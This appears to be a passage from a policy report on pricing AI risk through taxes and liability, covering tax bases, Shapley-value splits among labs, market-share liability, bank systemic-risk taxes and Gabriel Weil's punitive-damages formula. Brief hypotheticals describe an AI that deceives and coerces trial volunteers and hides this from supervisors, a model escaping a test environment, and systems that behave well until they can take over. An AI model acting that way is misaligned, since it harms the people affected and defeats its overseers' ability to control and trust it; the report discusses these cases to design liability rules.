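| Tokens sold | Poorly | From bills, except on private machines | Run models in-house | Internal use |
| Releases | Only for public misuse | Yes | Call a new model an update | Keeping models secret |
| Dangerous capabilities | Best, if the tests are good | Only with independent tests | Train for the test | Safer models, or better test results |

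Charging for computing power and adjusting the rate by test results could work better than using any single base. The government could charge for all the computing power a developer uses, including for its own research, and raise the rate if the developer's models do badly in independent tests. A developer that cheated on the tests would still pay the basic rate, and an honest one would have a reason to make its models safer.

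### Paying for safety through the tax code

Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* proposes changing the tax credits that companies already get for research and development. It would reward safety research, give credits to customers who buy safe AI, and impose rising penalties on companies that don't comply, with the penalty money going to public safety research.

A tax credit for safety research is like a subsidy for a factory's filters. Like an offset, it needs no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, but it normally depends on how much a company spends rather than what the spending achieves. It can also reward work the company would have done anyway, which is the problem of additionality. If a developer already spends $500 million on safety and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $550 million, the government pays $110 million for $50 million of extra work. A 20% credit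 on only the increase would cost $10 million.

As with offsets, companies could also claim ordinary product work as safety research. Similarly, House members from both parties asked the Treasury in October 2026 to look into reports that companies were claiming the existing credit for data center development, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

### Which harms are easiest to tax

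Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of harm from AI that could count as externalities, going well beyond catastrophe. Each has its own measurement problem.

| Harm | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity and water costs near data centers | AI shares data centers with other computing |
| Lost jobs and lower wages | Hard to separate from ordinary productivity growth |
| Emissions and electronic waste | Depend on location, energy source and cooling |
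| False information | Hard to trace to a particular output |
| Discrimination | Individual cases are hard to see and link to a system |
| Loss of privacy | Hard to value, and often hidden until someone misuses the data |
| Cyberattacks | Nobody knows in advance which capabilities criminals will use |
| Catastrophe | The capabilities, the probability and the expected harm are all speculative |

They think some of these harms may be unsuitable for a tax. A price on discrimination, for instance, could imply that a company is allowed to discriminate as long as it pays.

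They argue that the possibility of catastrophe does harm even if none occurs, because people live in fear and spend money on precautions. Developers can add to that fear by advertising how powerful their models are. This harm is real and easier to measure than the chance of extinction, but it would make a bad tax base because a company that warned the public honestly would owe more than one that kept quiet.

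For catastrophic and other risks from very large models, Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may be appropriate. It would reach the companies that gain the most, but they acknowledge that it doesn't put a price on any particular harm. Two equally profitable developers would pay the same even if one was far more reckless, and a reckless developer that made a loss would pay nothing. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on a true windfall doesn't discourage the investment that produced it. That helps raise revenue, but it means the tax would do little to reduce risk.

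Faivre and Cen also warn of several broader problems:

- A tax could slow useful innovation or push companies abroad.
- Developers have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered.
- Vague definitions could catch harmless software or miss dangerous systems.
- Companies could pass the cost on to smaller businesses and poorer customers.
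- A uniform rate could be wrong in many places, since a gallon of water matters more in a drought.
- Companies could treat the tax as permission to continue, or spend more effort on avoiding it than on reducing harm.

Lobbying may be the most serious of these for a tax on catastrophic risk. Companies would have far more to dispute in a tax based on safety tests than in one based on a count of chips, so the tax base that tracks the risk best may also be the easiest for them to weaken.

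Faivre and Cen don't recommend a particular tax, but think the case is strongest for taxes aimed at specific harms. They also see taxes as a way to pay for regulators. In the 2026 budget, Congress provided up to $10 million for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Senate staff, the biggest technology companies were due to spend about $700 billion on data centers that year. A 0.01% levy on that spending would raise $70 million, enough to pay for much better tests even if it deterred nobody.

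### What politicians want to tax

American politicians made many proposals to tax AI in 2026, nearly all of them aimed at the harms that are easier to measure.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies | Yearly payments to every American |
| Representative Greg Casar | Tokens and certain transactions | Creating jobs |
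| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Energy used by data centers | Sharing the gains from AI with families |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centers' gross receipts | Helping affected workers and communities |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Contributions from technology companies | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| OpenAI | Profits, capital gains and automated labour | Relying less on payroll taxes |

Casar's bill would start with a 2% tax on tokens and a 3% tax on transactions, and raise both rates as unemployment rose, according to PolicyRisk. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Common Dreams quoted Casar arguing that revenue would grow if AI use and layoffs grew together. But a dangerous model that put nobody out of work would be taxed at the lowest rate.

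Wyden's tax is the Senate staff plan, and its drafters wrote that it would not end data center development. They suggested a rate in the low single digits, while Senator Ruben Gallego proposed 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Even a low rate on receipts can take much of a company's profit. If a data center takes in $100 million and makes a $5 million profit, a 3% tax takes 60% of that profit before any other taxes. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that total taxes could exceed 100% of profits in some parts of the country.

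Virginia has gone further than Congress by passing the country's first tax on data centers' electricity use, though it kept a sales tax exemption for their equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). Wyden is due to chair the Senate's tax committee in 2027, but Akin's lawyers think Congress is more likely to remove data centers' tax breaks than to pass his full plan. One such bill, from Senator Mark Warner, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. That is about the expected harm from a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing all Americans, if each life is valued at $10 million.

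None of these proposals bases its rate on catastrophic risk. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI's paper mentions "misaligned systems evading human control", but the taxes the paper suggests are a response to lost jobs and shrinking payroll taxes.

Sanders's proposal would take half the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts, a stake he values at $7 trillion, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The fund would pay out 5% a year, which comes to about $1,000 per person each year, rather than the $1,000 a month in the title. Seven trillion dollars is roughly the expected harm from a 0.2% chance of killing all Americans, but the match is a coincidence. A company would give up half its stock regardless of how much risk it took, so the tax wouldn't reward caution. The government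 would also get voting rights and board seats, which it could use to make a company slow down.

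## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

A government that knew the total risk from AI would still have to divide the charge among those who contribute to it. Tetraspace gave every researcher an equal share, which is simple but assumes that everyone adds the same amount of risk. One company's contribution can also depend on what the others do, so its share isn't always obvious.

### Leaders and followers

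A carbon tax mostly avoids the problem of dividing responsibility. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so the government can charge everyone the same price per tonne. In a comment on Sammet and Wale's proposed training data tax, James Lester argued that AI is different because the first company to train a more capable model adds a large risk by moving the whole field forward, while companies that later build something similar add less. He thought that once GPT-5 was out, charging $1 billion for a model as powerful as ChatGPT would make no difference to existential risk.

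Lester suggested a levy on each new model with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one, in proportion to how far it exceeded that threshold. If the leading model had 1 trillion parameters, the threshold would be 300 billion. The levy would then apply to 700 billion parameters of a new model the same size as the leader, 100 billion of a model with 400 billion, and none of a model with 200 billion. He meant these details only as an illustration. Tests of what models can do would probably locate the frontier better than parameter counts.

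Followers can still add a lot of risk. A company that copies last year's best model and lets anyone download it may give criminals something the leader kept behind safeguards. Each extra company is also another place where someone could steal a dangerous system. Lester acknowledged that his argument relied on an intuition that risk depends mainly on a model's size relative to the best one, and said he might change his mind.

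He also guessed that fewer than five companies at any time have a realistic chance of being first to build AI as capable as humans, and that no more than about 20 could meaningfully advance the field. Instead of a tax, he preferred an international body that grants permission for the largest models, because so few companies are involved. But having few companies also makes a tax easier to tailor, because a regulator can study each one individually.

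### One risk, three ways to split it

Suppose three laboratories can each build a certain system, and there is a 6% chance of catastrophe if any of them does. The second and third copies add no further risk. There are at least three ways to work out what each laboratory owes.

The first method is to ask how much risk each adds, given what the other two are doing. If all three build, each adds nothing, because the risk would still be 6% if only two of them built. None of them would therefore owe a tax on marginal damage, although together they created the whole risk.

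Another way is to charge each laboratory for the risk it added when it arrived. The first to build owes for the full 6%, and the other two owe nothing.

The third is the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Three laboratories can arrive in six orders, and each laboratory comes first in two of them. It adds 6% in those two orders and nothing in the other four, which averages 2%.

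If the risk instead arises only when all three take part, perhaps because each supplies an essential piece, any one of them could prevent the catastrophe by staying out. Each therefore adds 6% given the other two, and the contributions sum to 18%.

| How the 6% risk arises | What each adds, given the other two | What each added on arrival | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory is enough | 0% | 6% for the first, 0% for the others | 2% each |
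| All three must take part | 6% | 6% for the last, 0% for the others | 2% each |
| Each adds a separate 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% each |

The last row is like carbon, and all three methods agree on it. (It ignores the small chance of two separate disasters.) The methods disagree in the other rows because of how the contributions interact, so better measurement of the total risk would not settle the disagreement.

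Contributors' shares of responsibility can add up to more than 100% without error. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. She and the two judges who voted for her are each fully responsible for the victory, because each made the difference between winning and losing.

### What each rule encourages

To see how the rules affect behaviour, suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, so that a 6% risk is $60 billion of expected harm. Each laboratory would make $15 billion by building the system. If any one laboratory is enough to create the risk, the three together would make $45 billion and cause $60 billion of expected harm, so it would be better if none built it.

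A tax on the risk each laboratory adds, given what the others do, does not stop all three from building. If each expects the other two to build, it expects a tax of zero, because dropping out alone would not lower the risk, and so it goes ahead. The tax is accurate for each laboratory, but it does not reduce the risk they create together.

Charging the first mover works better here, because nobody would pay $60 billion to make $15 billion. If one laboratory builds anyway, the others can follow without paying, which is reasonable when they add nothing to the harm. But the rule rewards waiting for someone else to go first. If each laboratory could make $25 billion, the total gain of $75 billion would exceed the harm, yet none would want to go first. Companies would also argue about who was first, and some might keep a new system secret until a rival had announced one.

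With the Shapley value, a laboratory that builds alone owes $60 billion, two owe $30 billion each and three owe $20 billion each, so none would build for a profit of $15 billion. However, a laboratory that has already built would save $30 billion by persuading a second to build, so the rule rewards laboratories for drawing others into dangerous work. It also rewards mergers, because if two of the three laboratories merged and the government treated them as one, their combined bill would fall from $40 billion to $30 billion with no change in the risk.

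A charge based on the Shapley value can also be too low. Suppose the risk arises only if all three take part, and each makes $25 billion whatever the others do. The best result is for two to go ahead, making $50 billion and causing no harm. A third would add $25 billion of profit and $60 billion of harm. It would join if charged only its Shapley share of $20 billion, but would stay out if charged the full $60 billion, and the other two would then owe nothing.

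Any charge above $25 billion would keep the third laboratory out. But any of the three could turn out to be the third, so each has to face that charge. The threatened charges then total more than $75 billion, although the harm is only $60 billion. A government that wants to change behaviour can accept this excess because it doesn't expect to collect the money. But contributions to a compensation fund should match the harm it has to cover, so the Shapley value is a better way to set them.

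Philosophers have found similar faults in equal shares. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines five people who save 25 lives together when four would have been enough. Equal shares credit each of them with five lives, so the fifth person would seem justified in staying rather than leaving to save one other life. But if she left, the five would save 26 people in total instead of 25.

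Derek Parfit's Second Rescue Mission shows that equal shares can also understate a person's contribution. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save 50 other people alone. Her equal share of the first mission is 25 lives, so leaving looks better, even though the 100 would then die.

Under uncertainty, an equal charge can match a tax on each laboratory's expected marginal damage. Suppose nobody knows whether it takes one, two or three laboratories to create the 6% risk, and each possibility is equally likely. If two are already building, the third matters only if the number is three, so it adds a third of 6%, or 2%. The same is true of each of the others, so both rules charge each laboratory for 2%. But as researchers learn how the risk arises, the equal charge will become harder to defend.

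### If someone else would do it anyway

People who work on capabilities often say that someone else would do the job if they refused. Suppose a researcher's work would add 10 units of risk, and the next-best candidate's would add 9. If she declines and the company hires the other candidate, the risk is only 1 unit lower, which is her counterfactual contribution.

That calculation leaves out what happens after the replacement is hired. He leaves a job or gives up another offer, so the employer he left or turned down has to find someone too. Sometimes this chain ends with a post that nobody fills. If that happens after one refusal in five and prevents 10 units, while the other four refusals prevent one unit each, a refusal prevents an average of 2.8 units. This is much less than 10 but almost three times the one unit in the first calculation.

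Replaceability is a stronger objection to a voluntary offset than to a tax. A researcher who pays for the full 10 units may be paying for harm that would have happened without her. But if the charge applies to every capabilities researcher, it also applies to her replacement, and hiring either of them costs the company more. Similarly, if every laboratory is taxed, work that moves to a rival is still taxed, as long as the rival is in a country that collects the tax.

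The argument resembles an older one about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveyed the moral principles that might require individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and found none that he could defend. One drive in a car that burns a lot of fuel seems to make no difference to the climate. A government could still tax the fuel, because a tax can reduce total emissions even if no single drive is wrong.

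Kagan's reply is that many acts which seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 doesn't notice most individual purchases. But one customer in 25 triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know where she falls in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so on average she causes one to suffer. More generally, if *n* people act and one of them triggers harm *B*:

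expected harm from one person's act = (1/*n*) × *B* = *B*/*n*

Kagan rejects equal shares as an accounting method, but his formula gives the same number, *B*/*n*. He reaches it by averaging over possible outcomes, so it no longer applies to someone who learns that she is nowhere near the trigger.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this reply, partly by pointing to buffers in supply chains, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains. If shops and suppliers routinely absorb small changes in demand, a customer may have good reason to think her purchase is far from any point that would trigger an order, and that her chance of causing one is much lower than 1 in 25.

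If a famous AI company has hundreds of applicants for each post, one refusal is unlikely to leave it short of staff. A refusal by one of the few people who know how to run a very large training project could delay the project by months. If the number of researchers eventually depends on how many people are willing to do the work, some refusals must have a larger effect than average to make up for those that have none.

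The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that in cases like these some individual acts have no chance of making a difference, and others have a chance so small that, for practical purposes, they make none. One response is to blame people simply for taking part in a group that does harm. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that this isn't enough, because we first need to explain how a person's act matters to the outcome. Participation can then be an additional reason. A tax on harm must likewise start with how each payer affects the risk, since a government that charged everyone connected with AI regardless of their effect would be raising revenue rather than pricing harm.

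*Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit 1984) discusses two men who shoot Parfit at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither man makes him worse off, given what the other does, but Parfit argued that they act wrongly because they harm him together. He withdrew this appeal to what people do together in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). He argued instead that if neither man knows about the other, each is to blame because he is attempting murder. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, he argued, each made the other more likely to shoot and was wrong to agree.

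The second version is closer to the situation of AI companies that justify building by pointing to one another. If a company's public promise to build no matter what convinces a rival that holding back is pointless, the company has helped create the situation in which its own restraint would make no difference, so it can't use that situation as a complete excuse.

Parfit also noted that a person who can't improve the outcome alone should still try if trying requires no sacrifice and others might do the same. But when it does require a sacrifice and too few others join in, trying makes things slightly worse. A laboratory that gives up $15 billion while two others carry on loses the money, and the risk stays at 6%. Taxing all three at once removes this problem because none has to act first.

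### Everyone else in the chain

Developers contribute to AI risk, but so do the chipmakers who supply their hardware, the investors who fund them, the customers who pay them, and the people who misuse the finished models. Including these groups can greatly change how responsibility is divided.

The Shapley value divides a risk by averaging how much each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. In an example with one chipmaker and two laboratories, the laboratories need the chips to build models, and the risk is 6% whether one or both build. The chipmaker completes the dangerous combination in four of the six possible orders, and each laboratory does so in one. The chipmaker is therefore assigned 4 percentage points of the risk and each laboratory 1, so the chipmaker would pay two-thirds of the bill despite building no models. If there were two chipmakers, and either could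 supply both laboratories, each of the four companies would be assigned 1.5 points.

Regulators may not need to divide a tax along the supply chain. A laboratory that owes more tax will try to raise its prices and pay less for chips, and its investors will bear whatever it cannot pass on. Customers and suppliers therefore bear part of the tax without a separate calculation for each. The final split depends mainly on how easily each group can buy, sell or invest elsewhere. If customers can switch to an untaxed product, investors and chipmakers will bear more.

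A slightly higher subscription price won't deter some users, such as a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital. The attack requires both the criminal's decision and the developer's failure to prevent it, so it resembles the case in which each contributor could have prevented the whole harm, and both should have a strong reason to do so. Because criminals can rarely pay for such damage, the law usually relies on prison to deter them, and some proposals place all the financial liability on developers.

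Responsibility is harder to assign to safety staff because it can be unclear whether their work raises or lowers risk. Suppose a safety researcher reduces a model's risk from 6% to 4%, and the laboratory releases it. If the laboratory would have released the model anyway, she lowered the risk by 2 percentage points. If it would have held the model back without her work, she raised the risk by 4 points. The government doesn't need to settle this for each employee if it taxes the laboratory on the remaining risk. In the first case, her work lowers the tax bill. In the second, the laboratory has to pay tax on the 4% risk before it can profit from the release.

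### Making rivals hurry

A laboratory can add risk by making others move faster, even if it builds nothing dangerous itself. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes a developer that releases information about its model and training methods. Lagging laboratories use the information to catch up, and the leaders respond by speeding up and taking less care. Weil strongly supports liability for AI harms, but he thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for harm from the resulting race, because too many other people's decisions come between the release and the harm.

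Suppose laboratory A releases a model that carries a 1% risk. Its rival B had planned a careful release with a 2% risk but skips some tests in response, which raises its risk to 4%. The total risk is 5% (again ignoring the chance of two disasters at once), compared with 2% if A had done nothing, so A's counterfactual contribution is 3%. B's is 4%, since only A's 1% would remain if B stayed out. The two contributions add up to 7%, more than the total risk, because either laboratory could have prevented the extra 2%, so it is counted twice.

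If the government taxes each laboratory only on its own model, laboratory A pays for a 1% risk and laboratory B for a 4% risk. The payments match the total risk, but A has no reason to consider how B will react. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, A pays $10 billion even though its decision added $30 billion of expected harm.

Charging B in full reduces the problem, since skipping the tests now adds $20 billion to its tax. But B will still hurry if doing so brings it $30 billion of sales that would otherwise go to A. Most of that $30 billion is a transfer from A to B, while the extra risk is a loss to everyone. So A's release can still do harm through B even when B pays for all its own risk.

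A government could add a surcharge for provoking rivals, but it would have to predict their reactions. An impressive release might panic one company and persuade another to give up. A dangerous one might alarm the public and lead to regulation that slows everyone down. The effects can also last for years. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI partly because he feared what Google's leaders would do with very powerful AI, but hardly anyone would charge Google for the risks OpenAI later created.

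A surcharge on disclosure would also lead companies to share less of the information that outside researchers need to find flaws in their models. It would make more sense to charge for releasing details that help others train powerful models than for publishing test results, although some documents contain both.

### Dividing damages by market share

Courts have had to divide responsibility among companies when nobody could show which of them caused an injury. The best-known case concerned diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in their daughters, but not for at least 10 or 12 years. About 200 companies had sold DES, and Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could not find out who had made the drug her mother took.

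Two existing rules might have helped Sindell. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court held each of them liable for the full damage unless he could clear himself. But both hunters were in court, while Sindell's appeal involved only five of about 200 possible culprits. A federal court had also allowed a claim against six makers of blasting caps, practically the whole American industry, who had followed a common safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association. That court warned that a rule fair to five or ten producers might be unfair to many small ones.

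Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, writing for the Supreme Court of California, adopted a new rule:

company's payment = damages × company's share of the market for the drug

Sindell had to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Any company could escape liability by proving that it had not made the DES her mother took. One had already done so by showing that it began making DES after Sindell was born. Mosk reasoned that over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done.

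Under a later California decision, *Brown v. Superior Court*, each company owes only its own share of the damages, according to Mondaq. If a victim's damages are $1 million and the companies in court sold 90% of the drug, she receives $900,000. Critics object that the rule makes companies pay without proof that they injured the person suing them.

Leading AI developers are closer in number to the six makers of blasting caps than to the 200 makers of DES. If they all followed the same inadequate safety standard and shared control of the risk, a court might have grounds to hold them jointly responsible. Dividing liability by market share would suit AI less well. All the companies in *Sindell* used an identical formula, so a company with twice the sales probably caused about twice the harm, but AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their safeguards work.

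For smaller harms, a court could adjust for that. Suppose criminals used an unidentified chatbot to plan an attack, and tests have measured how often each model helps with such requests.

| Developer | Share of use | Requests it helps with | Share × rate | Share of damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 45% | 9% | 45% |

Developer C has the fewest users but pays the most, which gives it a reason to improve its safeguards. The calculation assumes that criminals choose models in the same proportions as everyone else. If they seek out the models with the weakest safeguards, C should pay even more.

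Market-share liability can't deal with extinction because there would be nobody left to sue. It also depends on knowing what the companies sold and what harm the product did. By 1980, DES had been on sale for decades and doctors had identified the resulting cancers.

### Taxing banks for their part in a crisis

A proposed tax on banks comes closer to what an AI tax would need, because it would charge each bank in advance for its expected contribution to a crisis. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) starts from the idea that one bank's failure does little harm to the wider economy if other banks are healthy. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings after it failed in 1995, and the financial system carried on. But when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the system as a whole was short of capital (owners' money that absorbs losses), and businesses and households then found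 it harder to borrow.

In their model, a crisis begins when the total capital of all banks falls below a set fraction of their total assets. The best tax on each bank is:

tax = (αg/c) × P(bank fails) × ES + (e/c) × P(crisis) × SES + a constant

The first part covers the bank's own failure. ES is its expected loss if it fails, α is the share of its debt the government guarantees, and g is the cost to the government of each dollar it pays out. The second part covers the wider crisis. SES, or systemic expected shortfall, is how far the bank's capital is expected to fall below its required level in a crisis, and e is the damage to the economy from each dollar of capital the system lacks. c measures how much it costs banks to raise capital, and the tax is lower when c is higher. The constant adjusts the total the government collects.

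For example, a bank with $100 billion of assets might need $8 billion of capital but expect to have only $3 billion left in a crisis, a shortfall of $5 billion. If a crisis has a 2% chance of happening, each dollar of shortfall causes $2 of damage and c is 1, the second part of the tax is $200 million. The bank can lower it by holding more capital or taking fewer risks that go wrong at the same time as everyone else's.

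The shares also add up to the total. If one bank is $5 billion short in a crisis, another is $3 billion short and a third has $1 billion to spare, the total shortfall is $7 billion. If the first two merge, the new bank is $8 billion short, so their combined bill stays the same, whereas under the Shapley value it would change. This works because Acharya and colleagues assume that harm rises in proportion to the total shortfall once a crisis has begun, which rules out the kind of interaction that made the three laboratories hard to charge.

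The regulator has to estimate the chance of a crisis and each bank's loss if one occurs, but doesn't need to know every bank's investment opportunities. Pedersen (2018) lists stricter capital requirements and compulsory insurance against systemic losses as other ways to give banks the same incentives.

A similar tax on AI developers could use this formula:

tax = probability of catastrophe × loss × chance that this developer's system would be the cause, if a catastrophe happened

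If a catastrophe had a 1% probability and would cause a $1 trillion loss, the industry would owe $10 billion. If experts thought that a catastrophe would have a 60% chance of coming from one company, 30% from a second and 10% from a third, the companies would owe $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. The experts could disagree about the total risk and still agree on the shares. But the formula leaves out harm from provoking rivals, and it doesn't clearly determine how to divide the charge when a disaster requires several companies' systems at once.

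The larger obstacle is data. Acharya and colleagues estimated a bank's losses in a crisis from its average stock return on the market's worst 5% of days, about a dozen a year. In the year to June 2007, Bear Stearns lost an average of 3.15% on those days, the third-worst result among large American financial companies. It also had the most assets relative to the market value of its shares. Nine months later, it became the first major company in the group to effectively fail.

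Bear Stearns also came first in a ranking that combined both measures with the type of company, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, all of which got into serious trouble. The researchers used losses from the crisis to decide how much weight to give each measure, so the ranking is less impressive as a forecast than it looks. But the measures themselves used data from before the crisis, and they helped to explain which companies did badly.

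Even with daily share prices, extrapolating from bad days to a crisis required assuming that extreme losses follow a certain statistical pattern. For AI, the nearest equivalent to bad days would be incidents and near misses, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. Nobody knows whether a company that records many small incidents is more likely to cause a catastrophe or is only better at noticing incidents. And while a bank can't hide a fall in its share price, AI companies decide how much to report, so a tax based on incidents would reward those that reported less.

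## Collecting the money before a disaster

The proposed bank tax would collect money before a crisis. Courts usually make a company pay after it has hurt someone. This approach fails for the worst AI disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

### How bankruptcy limits what a company fears

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets. Owing $100,000 after an accident is no worse for him than owing $30,000, since either debt takes everything he has. The table applies the same reasoning to an AI developer that has $100 billion to lose and runs a 1% risk of a disaster.

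| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Damages the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Everyone dies | $820 trillion | Nothing |

Once the damages pass $100 billion, more harm costs the developer nothing. Shavell concluded from this that an electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant isn't worth the risk, and might then spend too little on safety.

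The problem is smaller under negligence law, where a careful person owes nothing, than under strict liability, where anyone who causes harm must pay for it. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of Shavell's $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it's worth taking. Under strict liability, the man has only $30,000 to lose, so the precaution saves him 5% of that, or $1,500, and he doesn't take it. Under negligence law it saves him the full 10%, or $3,000, so he does. But this only works if a court knows which precautions to expect, and nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe.

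People with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's man bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he could otherwise leave to his victims. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that this tends to make people more careful only when insurers can observe how much care they take. When insurers can't, people may take less care than before. The requirement can also shut out people with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile, which for AI would mean small companies.

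### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to charge for catastrophic risks when they rule on smaller accidents. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost.

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compared AI to driving. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Under the same negligence rules, a court wouldn't ask whether a developer should have built a system at all. American law already applies strict liability to activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care, and Weil would extend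 it to some AI development.

The amount of insurance required would grow with a model's dangerous abilities, and a developer without an affordable policy or enough capital of its own couldn't release the model. Weil included the requirement partly because some developers think the risk is tiny and so won't worry about being sued. An insurer with its own money at stake would probably be more cautious.

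Punitive damages would charge developers for the risk of harm too large to insure. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them fall ill, each suffering $100,000 of harm. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but a system that would do this could have done something far worse. If the jury decides that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. That sum would be divided among the hundred patients as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

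Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one victim receives.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the harm this victim suffered.
- CT is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate.
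- EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the larger risk. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they cut the larger risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries that courts can compensate.

In the drug trial, every patient has the same injury, so EP equals EA and each receives $20 million of the $2 billion. If the system had deceived only 50 of the patients, with an EP of 1, and the other 50 had fallen ill because of an ordinary dosing error, with an EP of 0.2, the average would be 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but more of it would go to the patients whose cases reveal most about the larger danger.

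A developer's expected payment also depends on how likely a small accident is to come first. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion and would not be charged for most of the risk. Weil's definition of CT corrects for this by using the *expected* compensable harm, which is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each patient's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each patient would receive a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million. But when Weil explains how to estimate CT, he suggests counting the harm the system has actually done, which brings each award back to $20 million.

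The larger award is the right one for deterrence, but it adds up to $20 billion. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. So if warnings are rare, the punitive damages may themselves be too large to collect.

### Whether warnings would come, and what juries would make of them

A developer might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $50 million filter would stop the system from harming trial patients but do nothing about the 0.2% chance of catastrophe, while $500 million of research would halve that chance. If the patients are the only possible victims of a small accident, the filter would save the developer $2 billion in punitive damages and the research would save it $1 billion, so it would buy the filter.

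Weil accepts that this could happen, but his formula offers some protection. A filter that protected only half the patients would save nothing in punitive damages, because the remaining 50 would share the same $2 billion. The developer gains only if it eliminates every case that could lead to a lawsuit. The formula also uses EP to direct more money towards accidents that are hard to prevent without making the system safer. But because it compares each injury's link to the larger risk with the average, the victims would still share the full $2 billion if every link were weak. The developer would then have a strong reason to prevent injuries that had little to do with the larger risk. A court could refuse punitive damages when all the links are weak, but then nobody would pay for that risk.

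A very capable AI might also behave well until it could do enormous damage. Weil replied that a system might try to take over and fail, or might care only about the task in front of it and not mind getting caught. He added that the scheme could work even if no such cases occurred, as long as developers expected them. But he conceded that other policies would be necessary if developers could be confident of avoiding near misses.

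Juries would also have to guess the size of a disaster that never happened. Weil suggests that experts test whether a system can cause a particular catastrophe and estimate how likely it would be to do so. If there was a 2% chance that a model could carry out an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, and a 5% chance that it would carry out the attack if it were able to, this would add $1 billion to N. The sum over all the catastrophes tested would be a minimum, since experts will miss some.

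He argues that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. He thinks juries can make mistakes as long as they aren't biased in one direction, but that is true only if the company can pay even the largest awards in full. Suppose half of all juries would award $200 million and half $3.8 billion, averaging the correct $2 billion. A company with $2 billion would pay all of the small award but only $2 billion of the large one, so it expects to pay $1.1 billion.

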